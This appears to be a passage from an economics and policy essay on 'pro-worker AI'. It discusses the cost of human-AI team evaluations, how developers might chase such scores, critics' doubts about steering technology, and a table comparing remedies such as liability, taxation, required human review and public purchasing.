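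The obvious objection to these tests is their cost, which depends on the task. If people got 80% of questions right with one model and 82% with another, a tester would need about 6,000 answers per model, from many different people, to detect the difference reliably. At five minutes per answer and $20 an hour, that would cost about $10,000 per model, which a large developer could easily afford. If each task took a professional a full day at $50 an hour, it would cost $2.4 million. The tests would be most expensive for the long tasks that companies now sell agents to do. Simulated users would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underrepresent fatigue and bias.

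Developers compete on scores that depend on people's judgement. One precedent in the paper is LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. In April 2025, Meta reached second place there with an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. So developers might well pursue a score for how a person and an AI perform together, and some would find ways to raise it without helping anyone. The simplest would be to build a model so accurate that people only have to agree with it. To prevent that, the test would have to measure how far the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, and that margin shrinks as models improve.

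The effect of a team score on sales would depend on the buyer. A company that wants to remove people from its support desk has no reason to consult one. But most of the software buyers in BCG's survey wanted only partial autonomy, and they have little beyond vendors' claims with which to judge how well products work with their staff.

### Can anyone steer a technology?

Gans doubts that economists can judge in advance which technologies will help workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say an AI teaching aid would help teachers by letting them do more sophisticated work, and that schools might eventually hire more teachers. Gans replies that the same tool might let less-skilled people teach effectively, which would reduce the value of a teacher's expertise. He likes such tools, but he doesn't think anyone can be sure which effect will be larger.

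The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, takes this further in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), arguing that steering technology toward particular jobs can lock in today's assumptions about work. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading but also helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. Private companies are closer to their markets, so AEI expects them to spot such uses sooner than officials. Both critics want policymakers to identify a market failure before intervening.

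This is a serious objection to any policy that depends on sorting products into good and bad ones, but it is much weaker against a policy that makes people pay for costs they now impose on others. For example, a judge can award damages for a hacked server without having a view on the future of work.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Who has to predict which technology helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability to outsiders | Harm that neither vendor nor customer pays for | Nobody |
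| Contract charges for wrong answers | Customers' losses that vendors ignore | Nobody |
| Equal tax treatment | A tax advantage for machines or for people | Nobody |
| Automation tax | Displacement that brings little saving | Officials, when they define automation |
| Required human review | Harm to people who can't negotiate a contract | Legislators, when they list the uses and require a person |
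| Team scores | Buyers' lack of information | Test designers, but buyers can ignore them |
| Public purchasing | Possible underinvestment in tools for workers | The agency that buys |

Liability, contract charges and equal taxation hold up best against the objection. Required review holds up where errors are serious and the people affected have no other protection, especially if the law requires testing how well reviewers perform. Team scores add information without forcing anyone to act on it. Public purchasing and automation taxes are the most vulnerable to the objection, although a public school has to choose software whether or not anyone can predict its effects. It could at least run a trial in a few classrooms before a whole state buys.

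The remedies that hold up address mistakes, missing information and tax distortions. They would do little for a bookkeeper who loses her job to an accurate, fairly taxed agent. For workers like her, AEI proposes education, training and a stronger safety net, which don't require predicting what AI will do. Choi and Connell's adjustable tax would also respond, but only after wages or employment had fallen.
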